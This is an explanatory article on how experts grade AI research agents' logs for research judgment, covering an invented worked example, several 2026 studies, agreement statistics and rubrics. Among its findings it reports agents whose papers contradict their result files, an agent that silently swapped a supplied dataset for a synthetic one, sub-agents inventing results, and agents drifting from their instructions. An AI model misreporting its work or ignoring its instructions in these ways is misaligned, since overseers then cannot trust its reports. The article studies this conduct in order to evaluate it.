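# Expert review of AI research agent logs for the quality of research judgment

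## What expert review of research agent logs tries to measure

Expert review of research agent logs is a way to evaluate AI systems that do research, at present mostly in machine learning. Specialists read a system's log and grade its choices about what to try, what to conclude from the results and when to stop. Nearly all the direct evidence about this new method dates from 2026, and much of it comes from a handful of projects.

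A research agent is an AI model with tools (a command line, a web browser, rented graphics processors) that carries out a research project over many steps. One attempt at a project is a run. The agent starts from a brief that states a question and a budget. It searches the literature, lists hypotheses, writes code, launches experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next, and after some days it writes a paper. It can delegate parts of the work to sub-agents, which are additional model sessions that receive an instruction and return a report. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it summarizes older history from time to time. By the fourth day, the agent may have only a summary of what happened on the first.

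*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of a run into inputs (the instructions and the tools), execution (the loop of reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs) and outputs (what the agent submits and how a grader scores it). The time-ordered part of the record is the transcript, or log. The code, data, result files and drafts are the artifacts, and the final paper is the write-up. The transcript and artifacts together show the trajectory, the whole course of the run. A trajectory can be very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one run of several days in which the main agent and its sub-agents generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The sub-agents produced 89% of these tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls, launched sub-agents 79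 times and received 57 messages from a human operator.

### Judgment and execution

Research judgment is the quality of the choices about what to try, what evidence to seek, what to conclude and when to change course. Execution is the skill of carrying out those choices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly distinguishes engineering, which covers writing code and keeping the machines running, from research, which covers deciding what experiments to run and what their results mean. Many researchers call the ability to make these research decisions "taste". *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) defines taste as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's decisions.

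To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent has five days and 200 hours of GPU time to find out whether a small language model learns more from the same documents if it sees the easy ones first. The agent measures learning by the model's accuracy on a 1,000-question test. Five decisions shape the run.

| Decision | Hour | What the agent did | What else it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of hypothesis | 3 | Picked the boldest of three candidates: easy-first order raises final accuracy | Begin with the modest candidate, that the order only speeds up early learning |
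| 2. Size of the first test | 6 | Trained one pair of very small models, one on sorted and one on shuffled documents, for 4 processor-hours | Train five such pairs, for 20 processor-hours |
| 3. Reading of a null result | 10 | Saw 41.2% for sorted and 41.0% for shuffled, concluded that order makes no difference, and dropped the hypothesis | Call the result inconclusive and repeat the test |
| 4. Response to criticism | 70 | Added caveats and a narrower title after an AI reviewer objected that one pair of tiny models cannot support a general claim | Run the larger experiment that would answer the objection |
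| 5. Decision to stop | 96 | Declared the paper finished with 24 hours and 130 processor-hours left | Spend what was left on repeats |

The agent spent hours 10 to 70 trying other ways of sorting the documents, each time with a single pair of models, and drafting the paper. Nothing went wrong in the execution. The code ran, the numbers in the paper match the result files, and anyone could reproduce them.

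The problem is in the agent's choices, mainly decision 3. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 41% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000). If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.3 points either way. The observed gap of 0.2 points is therefore compatible with easy-first order raising or lowering accuracy by four points. This interval understates the uncertainty, because training the same model with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) produces somewhat different scores, and the agent never measured how much they vary. Decision 2 is easier to excuse, because starting with a small experiment is ordinary research practice and did harm only because of how the agent interpreted the result.

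Real agents have made much the same mistakes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers graded an agent's attempt at a question from their own unpublished paper. In the two main runs, the agents did nearly all of the engineering unaided, but they dropped their hypotheses after small tests, responded to criticism by adding caveats and spent less than half of their budget for model use. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

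### Why a final score is not enough

An agent can make a good decision and still get a bad result. If the best available hypothesis has a 30% chance of being right, an agent that picks it will be wrong seven times in ten, even though it made the best choice each time. An agent can also reach a true conclusion through poor judgment. Suppose a large study later finds that document order makes no difference. The invented agent's conclusion was then true, but at hour 10 it had almost no grounds for it, and the same habit of treating small null results as evidence of no effect would mislead it on the next project.

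Different ways of reaching a result can also earn the same score. Kirgis and colleagues, in their paper on log analysis, give the example of an agent that fixes a software bug. It may have understood the fault or copied the repair from the project's version history, and the test passes either way. Pilditch and colleagues point out that two research systems may write similarly rated papers when one has run many weak experiments and the other a few well-motivated ones.

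Luck averages out if the same agent runs on enough tasks, so with the quality of the coding held fixed, the average score will reflect how well the agent chooses. Some of the best evidence on research judgment comes from this method. But an average over runs doesn't show whether the decision at hour 10 was sound, and the method needs a score for each run, which open-ended research usually lacks. The 41.2% in the invented run measures a small language model, and no program could turn it into a mark for the research. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-ended tasks usually lack a simple pass/fail criterion, so judging the output takes expertise in the field and a good deal of reviewer time. Such runs are also expensive, so there are few to average over.

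### The procedure

A reviewer first gathers the transcript, the artifacts, the write-up and the brief. The brief is needed because a reviewer can't judge whether a four-hour test was too small without knowing that the agent had 200 hours available. Recovering exactly what the agent saw takes some work because, as Kirgis and colleagues observe, its instructions may be spread across the task, the surrounding software and the model provider's settings.

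The reviewers, or someone working for them, then find the decision points, which are the moments when the agent had at least two reasonable options and took one. Most of a long transcript is file listings, error messages and routine repairs, which contain no decision points. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can help by drawing a run as a tree of directions pursued, deferred and ruled out, with the reasons for each. Pilditch and colleagues had a language model label each of the main agent's 580 outputs by type of activity, and only two were labelled as forming a hypothesis. They warn that the labelling may be at fault, because each output got a single label and thinking about hypotheses can be scattered through other work. The hardest decisions to find are probably those that the agent did not treat as decisions. In the invented run, decision 3 might take up one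 sentence of the log, with no sign that the agent ever considered a repeat.

Each reviewer then grades alone with a rubric, which is a written guide to what earns each grade. In the simplest version, the reviewer marks each decision "sound" or "unsound" based on what the agent could have known at the time. This is hard to do when the reviewer already knows how the run ended.

With two or more sets of grades in hand, the organisers compare the graders. If competent reviewers cannot agree on which decisions were sound, their grades may reflect the reviewers more than the agent. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of decisions on which two reviewers gave the same grade, but it flatters them when one grade is much more common than the other. Two reviewers who each said "sound" 80% of the time, at random and without reading anything, would agree on most decisions. Cohen's kappa (κ)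 corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the standard formula, here with P for raw agreement and C for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Kappa is negative when two raters agree less often than expected by chance.

Take 100 decisions. Both reviewers call 70 of them sound and 10 unsound. On the other 20 they split evenly: ten that only the first reviewer calls sound, and ten that only the second does. Raw agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Each reviewer has said "sound" 80 times and "unsound" 20 times, so by chance both would say "sound" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both "unsound" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and

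κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38.

Medical researchers often label a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, acknowledges that these categories are arbitrary. The counts may be more informative. Of the 30 decisions that at least one reviewer called unsound, both reviewers called only 10 unsound. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers had agreed on 40 sound and 40 unsound decisions and split the other 20 as before, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. Reviewers who rarely differ can therefore have a low kappa on a run made up mostly of easy, sound decisions.

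Last, someone has to combine the grades into a verdict on the run. The easiest summary is the share of sound decisions, but it counts every decision equally, which suits the invented run badly. Decision 3 closed off the main line of work at hour 10, and decisions 4 and 5 were chances to repair the damage. Whether to count that as one mistake or three is a judgment call, which the review's designers should make before they see any grades.

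### Why the question matters now

AI companies are delegating more of the execution of research to their models. Anthropic says its models can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, and it identifies judgment in choosing goals as the gap between current systems and one that could design its own successor. To measure how fast that gap is closing, Anthropic tested models on 129 moments from real work sessions, picked because the researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour. Its best model of November 2025 proposed a better next step than the researcher's in 51% of cases, and its best model of April 2026 did so in 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was strong, the models proposed a better step only about 20% of the time. Another copy of the model graded the proposals and could see how each session had turned out.

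*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark supplies the problems and tests the other two abilities, which the paper calls experimental taste. It measures them by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. There are eight machine learning tasks, each scored automatically and limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Models and human experts only propose experiments and read the results, while a separate coding agent does the implementation. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt on each task serves as the standard. If that expert needs the full 40 hours to reach a score that the model passes after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 40 / 20 = 2.

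The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude, but all of it lies above 1. On these tasks, the model chose experiments more efficiently than the best expert did, which is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that AI agents lack research judgment. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

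It is less clear how far the result applies to open-ended work, because every task provides a clear score to work toward. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see the score while they worked. The benchmark also does not test how well models choose problems, and the evidence on that looks worse for them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 machine-written research proposals with what the same research communities later published, and found that the models fell well short in both the literature they cited and the ideas they stated. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety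 proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the humans.

Jaffe and Sherburn found in the transcripts of the eight tasks that the models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise, which the multiplier does not measure. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured the spread between repeated trainings in their first experiment and later rejected any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, one of the leading models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also bundled several trainings into one experiment and so seldom abandoned an idea partway, whereas the humans usually changed one thing at a time. These habits may do little harm on a benchmark with a quick, low-noise score, but in the invented run, failing to repeat a training ruined the project at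 hour 10.

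## What reviewers are given: the paper, the transcript, the code and the data

Most specialists given only the paper from the invented run would still object to its main fault, an unqualified conclusion drawn from one pair of very small models. But they could not tell how the agent came to make the mistake. The budget record would show that it gave up on the hypothesis after using 4 of its 200 processor-hours. The transcript might show whether it considered repeating the experiment and decided against it. If the agent had trained a second pair of models, got a different answer and left it out, the result files might show it.

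Two studies have compared what reviewers find with and without these extra records. In both, AI models did most of the reviewing, and many of the faults were errors or misreporting, so the results bear only indirectly on research judgment. The study by Kirgis and colleagues, who call their method shadow evaluation, is much smaller but bears more directly on research judgment.

### The paper and the files behind it

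*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, a setup in which three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, scored the papers on the 0–10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code, logs and result files. Finally, two of the study's authors inspected every paper alongside its files.

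| Agent | Mean score, paper only | Mean score, paper and files | Paper contradicts the files | Experiments too small | Plan not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% | 33% |

On the manuscripts alone, Claude Code scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). When reviewers could also see the files, every agent's score fell, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. But these scores came from different reviewers, who may just have been harsher, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the files. The manuscript-only reviewer was also a poor judge of quality. On 200 human papers, its average scores for accepted and rejected submissions differed by only 0.25 points, compared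 with 1.52 for human reviewers.

The faults are better evidence than the scores, though some have more to do with judgment than others. When a paper's numbers contradict its result files, the agent has reported its results carelessly or dishonestly, and a reviewer who sees only the paper will usually miss it. Such a contradiction is a strong reason to distrust the work, but weak evidence of whether the agent chose good experiments. Running experiments that are too small is a failure of judgment, and a careful reader can often spot it from the paper alone. Codex, for example, often described its own papers as pilot or feasibility studies.

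A reviewer needs both the plan and the code to check whether the agent carried out its plan. The agents wrote their plans knowing what hardware and time they had. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per project compared with 5.7 for Codex, and spent the least time on the work, 4.1 hours compared with 13.0 for Claude Code. That looks like poor judgment about what was feasible. In a single project, though, a reviewer can't tell from the plan and code alone why a planned experiment is missing. The agent may have forgotten an ablation (a rerun with one component removed), run out of time, or sensibly dropped it after an earlier result made it pointless.

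### What the transcript adds

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much the logs and code help an auditor. They examined two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the experiments that did best on the test data. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each project as having the fault or not, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

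Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time. The gain was largest for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, which makes sense because leakage occurs in the code. It was smallest for the choice of benchmarks, from 57.5% to 72.5%. Of the four faults, a poor choice of benchmarks is the closest to a failure of research judgment. Even with all the records, the model wrongly flagged 42% of the projects in which that choice was fine.

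These figures don't transfer directly to expert review. A specialist might get more out of the paper than the model did. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, including data leakage, and edited the logs to match, so those faults were certain to leave a trace. The model had detection rules for the fault in question, whereas a reviewer of research judgment often doesn't know in advance what went wrong. The model also received the logs and code together, so the overall figures don't separate their contributions. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion about manuscripts. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the journal version's figures as 53.7% from the manuscript and 81.5% with the other records.

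In one run in the 2025 version, the researchers gave Agent Laboratory a dataset, but the system made up a synthetic one instead. It wrote in the log that this would allow faster training or prototyping. The paper from that run didn't mention the switch, so a reviewer who read only the paper couldn't have graded that decision.

Many agents also keep their own research notes, which are easier to review because they are much shorter than the transcript and often organised by hypothesis. But the agent decides what goes into them, so they will probably omit any decision it did not notice making. A more structured record helps catch some faults. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes one in which software can check claims against experiments. In a test with faults planted in 23 such records, an automatic auditor caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment. It caught only 5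 of 23 "orphan" experiments, which, judging by the name, are experiments not attached to any claim. A reviewer checking whether an agent ignored an inconvenient result would most want to see these orphan experiments.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues published their study on August 10, 2026. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference, but not yet made public, so the agent could not find the answers in its training data or on the web. The original authors wrote the question for the agent without hinting at a promising approach, helped set the budget, and graded the agent's paper on the conference's review form.

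The first question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether one can break a language model's personality down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The study calls this the Personas run. The second, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about tables of data from examples in its input, without further training. The agent had to build an alarm for drops in the model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, using something specific to how such models work.

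Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. Each had $3,000 of credit for model use, a separate budget for graphics processors, a virtual machine and open web access. The time limit was 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24. The agents could check their time and spending at any time, and could get reviews of their drafts from a sub-agent and three outside AI tools. People intervened to fix a software fault, to grant the extension and to ask for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

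David Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6 overall ("reject"), and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). On the four-point scales, the Personas paper got 2 for quality, 1 for clarity, 2 for significance and 3 for originality, while the TabPFN paper got 1 for quality and 2 for each of the others. Both reviewers thought the literature reviews were impressive and the initial hypotheses were close to their own early ideas.

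The reviews show how much an expert can infer from a paper alone. Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could. He called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", though he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. A grader of research judgment has to be able to recognize, as he did, when results are right but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

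Elsewhere, the reviewers could see that a choice was odd but not why the agent had made it. Nguyen asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public. Africa wrote that the results seemed to come from post hoc choices. That comment could describe an agent that hid its failed experiments or one that openly changed its plans as it worked, and the two deserve very different grades. The study team read the agents' raw model calls and code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them.

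### What only the logs revealed

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, say the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. The TabPFN agent considered six distinct approaches and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left by the study's count. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and took the paper through ten rounds of AI review and revision, getting a "weak reject" each time. Nguyen could see the bad inference in the agent's paper, but he couldn't tell from it how much time the agent had left. The remaining time matters because a negative-results paper, which might be a reasonable way to salvage a project at hour 110, is hard to defend at hour 14.

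The Personas agent also treated a small early test as if it had settled the question, but it erred in the opposite direction. It planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. A quick test of the first method gave some basic positive results, and after five hours the agent ended its exploration and forgot about the other two.

From episodes like these, the team identified five failure modes:

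- **Misjudging the bar for publishable research.** The agents relied on hand-picked or synthetic data and presented underpowered results (from experiments too small to detect a plausible effect) as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** AI reviewers raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- **Failure to back out of dead ends.** The agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. Both could have given the question to a sub-agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and rarely did.
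- **Poor awareness of resources.** The Personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- **Instruction drift.** The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them. Both papers went over the page limit.

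Time and spending records help reviewers judge an agent's decision to stop, which looks very different if the budget had run out. The AI reviews show what the agent had been told about its drafts. The sub-agent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended acceptance for some early drafts, and both research agents cited that verdict in their final reports. A reviewer with these records can conclude that the agents knew about the objections and gave too much weight to the one favourable opinion.

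The logs also show good decisions that reviewers could not have seen in the papers. When a replication on a second model seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In five cases across the runs, a sub-agent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught it each time. Errors that the agent catches do not appear in the final draft, so reviewers who see only the paper will tend to underrate an agent that checks its work.

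### Disagreements about the cause

The study's coauthors agree on what the agents did but disagree about why they failed. Some attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, others to poor judgment or faulty reasoning, and others to "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent committed to a view too early and could not use later evidence against it. The coauthors use the label "creative problem solving" because the task called for it, and they acknowledge that this choice is subjective.

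Different explanations fit different stages of the logs. In the first fourteen hours, the TabPFN agent had plenty of ideas but dropped them on weak evidence, so poor judgment about evidence seems the better description. For the remaining hundred hours or so, the log would look much the same whether the agent lacked new ideas or had committed too early to one approach. One could try to separate these two explanations by giving a fresh copy of the model the results from hour 14, without the history, and asking it what to do next. If it proposed a good new approach, early commitment would look more likely.

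The setup may also be partly to blame. The software fault forced the team to reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues think this made little difference, because the two runs differed in the number of resets but not in the quality of the result. That argument is weak, because there were only two runs and they addressed different questions. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative-results paper.

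To check whether the framework was at fault, the team repeated the TabPFN project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. The new agent also ran underpowered experiments and made no novel contribution. Its budgeting failed differently, as it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It also found and used a dataset with a real-world shift, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on synthetic ones. The repeated failures make it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 alone explains the result, but this was one run on one of the two questions.

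### How far to trust the graders and the log readers

Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. This probably affected their grading. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". He might have reacted the same way to a good answer of a different kind. The graders also coauthored the study. Their objections are specific enough that I doubt any of this made them reject acceptable papers, but it could easily change the verdict on a borderline one.

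Kirgis and colleagues, who read the logs, state that some core members of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent, and that log analysis leaves room for readers to notice the failures they expect. Before the runs, they surveyed twelve collaborators. Seven said that if the agents fell short, creativity and judgment would be the main cause, which is close to what the team later reported. But the team did not find everything its collaborators had predicted. Most respondents expected the agents to get stuck in unresolvable errors and to report results selectively, and the team found neither.

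The team released the reviews, the survey and the records of the Personas run, but held back the detailed TabPFN logs because the original paper was still unpublished in August. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim of six approaches in fourteen hours, which rests on the team's own reading of those logs.

The findings may also not hold for newer models, such as Opus 5.5, which did very well on experimental taste. The evidence comes from five runs, including two early pilots without extended reasoning that the team judged too poor to send to the authors. Kirgis and colleagues plan more runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

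### Stated reasons and hidden reasoning

A log often includes the agent's stated reasons for a decision, which reviewers may be inclined to grade. These reasons are more text from the same model, and the decision may have had another cause. Luo and colleagues repeatedly asked Agent Laboratory to pick four benchmarks from a list of 20, shuffling the list for every run and changing nothing else. In 82.4% of the 945 runs that made a selection, it picked the first four. Someone reading a single log would see four benchmarks and perhaps a sensible reason for them, but no sign that the choice depended on the order of the list.

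The researchers ran a similar test on how The AI Scientist v2 chooses which experiment to take forward. They gave it five candidates, ranked by their scores on training and validation data. When the test scores agreed with that ranking, the system never chose the lowest-ranked candidate. When the researchers reversed only the test scores, it chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials. This is a serious mistake, because test data should be used only for the final check. Since nothing else had changed, the researchers could identify the cause without relying on the system's own account of its reasons. Organisers of an expert review could run the same kind of test by restarting the agent at an important decision point with one input changed. They would need a saved copy of the agent's state and several repeats, since a model may choose differently each time even when its inputs stay the same.

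Stated reasons are more useful as evidence of what the agent knew. Suppose the agent in the invented run wrote at hour 9 that one pair of models can't settle anything, and at hour 10 concluded that document order makes no difference. The reviewer can fairly use the first remark to fault the conclusion. Silence is weaker evidence, because an agent may consider something without writing it down. A reviewer can also compare a stated reason with what the agent did next. If Agent Laboratory really made up a dataset to prototype quickly, a reviewer would expect it to return to the real data before reporting results.

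Some model providers hide the reasoning or release only a summary of it. The reviewer can still list what the agent had seen by a given moment, from its instructions, the tool outputs and the files it had opened, and ask whether the action was reasonable on that basis. But the reviewer can't say which alternatives the agent considered, or tell a lucky choice from a well-founded one. A summary may also omit doubts that appeared in the full reasoning, so their absence is poor evidence of overconfidence. Even complete logs have limits, and Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may miss misconduct that never shows up in the logs.

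To grade an agent's decisions fairly, reviewers need the summaries the agent worked from as well as the original log. Once the software has summarized older history, the agent decides from the summary and whatever files it reopens, so a reviewer with the full transcript can see more than the agent could. If the summary on day four includes "document order has no effect" but omits that the test used a single pair of models, the agent's failure to question the result is partly due to the summary.

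## Rubrics: grading single decisions or the whole run

A reviewer who has the transcript, the files and the agent's summaries must still choose what to grade. Under a decision-level rubric, the reviewer grades each decision point, while a holistic rubric calls for one or a few grades for the whole run. The two rubrics can give different results for the same run, partly because a decision-level result depends on which moments count as decisions.

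### Cutting a run into decisions

*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a research decision as a recurring commitment that can be posed as a question about the current state of the project, takes an answer in a fixed form (such as yes or no, or one of four labels), and has a defensible correct answer to score against. The paper lists 24 types, including judging whether the evidence is sufficient, revising the plan, stopping, and choosing whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon the current direction.

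The condition about a correct answer is hard to meet in real research. Zeng and colleagues meet it by generating 2,000 cases from explicit rules, which also supply the answers. A small model trained on such cases got 89.4% right in a field it had not trained on. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model not trained on the rules, got 36.4% overall and 26% on the four-way choice of direction, about the same as guessing. The general model may be bad at research decisions, or a sensible reader might not guess the rules either. For expert review, the list of types is more useful than the answers, because whoever marks the decision points can check the log against it.

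Human projects, like agents' logs, consist mostly of routine work. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract decisions from the code histories of 599 machine learning projects by human researchers. The model went through the commits (saved sets of changes) in order and labelled each one as irrelevant, supporting or revising a decision already found, starting a new one, containing several, or uncertain. It had to support every decision with an exact excerpt from the stored code. It labelled 57% of commits irrelevant and found a median of 15 decisions per project, with a maximum of 205.

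In an agent's log, as in a commit history, a decision can span several entries or share one entry with other decisions. Under the rule that Gong and colleagues use, the trainings between hours 10 and 70 of the invented run would probably count as a few decisions about which sorting methods to try and one decision, never revisited, to train only one pair each time. Someone who graded every training separately would mark the agent down ten times for the same mistake.

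It is safer for someone other than the reviewers to mark the decision points before grading starts. People looking for mistakes tend to notice the moments when something went wrong, so the decisions they pick will look worse than the run as a whole. A language model can draft the list, though it will probably miss the same decisions that the agent missed.

Gong and colleagues restrict themselves to choices that left a trace in the code, and a failure to stop leaves none. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, make the same point about an agent that never thinks of a second hypothesis: "nothing can flag what was never written down". That is true of software that only searches the log, but an expert can bring in knowledge from outside it. There are at least three ways to do so:

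- Treat certain events as decision points whether or not the agent did. Every new result, every review of a draft and every declaration that the work is finished would qualify. In the invented run, this rule finds the decisions at hours 10, 70 and 96.
- Check at fixed intervals, say every 12 hours, whether the agent should have continued, modified, branched or abandoned its direction. Kirgis and colleagues report that both of their agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. A check every 12 hours would have raised the question about ten more times. To avoid counting one failure ten times, the reviewer can grade the first moment at which a change was clearly due and note how long the agent let it pass.
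- Show an expert the brief and the log up to the decision point, and ask for a list of options worth considering. Any option on that list but not in the log is an alternative that the agent either missed or never mentioned.

If the agent wrote down its alternatives, someone can test them. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent reads a recent paper, then proposes and ranks five inexpensive experiments. A separate system attempts all five, including those ranked last, which can show whether the agent passed over a better one. However, one good result from a low-ranked experiment doesn't prove that the ranking was unreasonable. The method would also be expensive for experiments that take days.

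Which decisions reviewers grade can affect the results more than how they grade them. For example, Anthropic's models looked much better on decisions where the human researcher had chosen badly than on those where the researcher had chosen well, so either set alone would mislead. Reviewers of agent logs face the same problem if they grade only the dramatic moments. One remedy is to fix the selection rule in advance, grade every decision that commits a large part of the budget or closes off a line of work, add a random sample of the rest, and report the two groups separately.

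### A decision-level rubric for the invented run

In decision 3, for example, the agent dropped its hypothesis at hour 10 after seeing 41.2% for sorted documents and 41.0% for shuffled ones. The reviewer answers six questions about this decision in writing, citing lines of the log, and then grades it.

1. What information did the agent have? It had two scores, a test of 1,000 questions, 196 processor-hours and 110 hours on the clock. It had no measure of how much scores vary between random seeds.
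2. Which alternatives did it consider? The log mentions none. It could have repeated the test, tried a larger model or set the hypothesis aside for later.
3. What could the test have shown? This question concerns decision 2, the size of the test, but the answer limits what the agent could conclude at hour 10. Suppose the smallest gain worth reporting is two points. A single pair needs a gap of about 4.3 points to stand out from the noise, so a true two-point gain had only about a 15% chance of showing up. The test was a reasonable check that the code worked, but it could hardly have confirmed the hypothesis.
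4. What did each option cost? The first test took 2% of the processor budget. Four more pairs would have taken another 8%, so cost is no excuse for skipping them.
5. Did the agent read the result correctly? Suppose it started out giving a two-point gain a 30% chance, against a 70% chance of no gain at all. With a standard error of 2.2 points, an observed gap of 0.2 is about 0.72 times as likely under a two-point gain as under none. The odds therefore fall from 30:70 to about 21.5:70, which is a probability of 24%. The agent behaved as if the probability had fallen to zero.
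6. Was it ready to change course? It set no condition for returning to the hypothesis, and when an AI reviewer objected at hour 70, it added caveats.

The sixth question needs careful wording, because changing course isn't always right. The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their first ideas too quickly and then kept the replacements for too long. Under a rubric that gave credit for every change of direction, they would have earned points for dropping their first ideas too quickly.

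The reviewer then needs a scale whose grades mean the same thing to everyone. The table describes each grade in general terms and gives an example of what would have earned it at hour 10.

| Grade | General description | Example at hour 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Takes an option that a strong researcher would choose, for reasons that fit the evidence | Works out that one pair cannot detect a two-point gain and trains four more before deciding |
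| 4 | Takes a good option when a slightly better one was available | Calls the result inconclusive and trains one more pair |
| 3 | Takes a defensible option with a weakness that was cheap to fix | Sets the hypothesis aside as untested, with a vague plan to return |
| 2 | Passes over a clearly better option that was within reach | Notes that the test was small and drops the hypothesis anyway |
| 1 | Contradicts the evidence in hand, or commits the project to a course that cannot answer the question | Concludes that order makes no difference and drops the hypothesis |

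The agent gets a 1 for this decision. For the other decisions, a reviewer might give 3 for the choice of hypothesis, 3 for the size of the first test, 2 for the response to criticism and 2 for stopping early. Another competent reviewer could easily score any of these a point higher or lower. The general descriptions still contain vague words such as "strong" and "clearly", so a review team would have to write examples for each common type of decision, which takes time.

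### Holistic scales

The conference form that Kirgis and colleagues used is a typical holistic rubric. Reviewers grade quality, clarity, significance and originality, give a separate overall grade, and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. The four criteria averaged 2.0 for the Personas paper and 1.75 for the TabPFN paper, but the overall grades were a full point apart. Two papers are too few to show how the graders weighed the criteria, though a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence would explain the TabPFN paper's lower overall grade. The two graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5.

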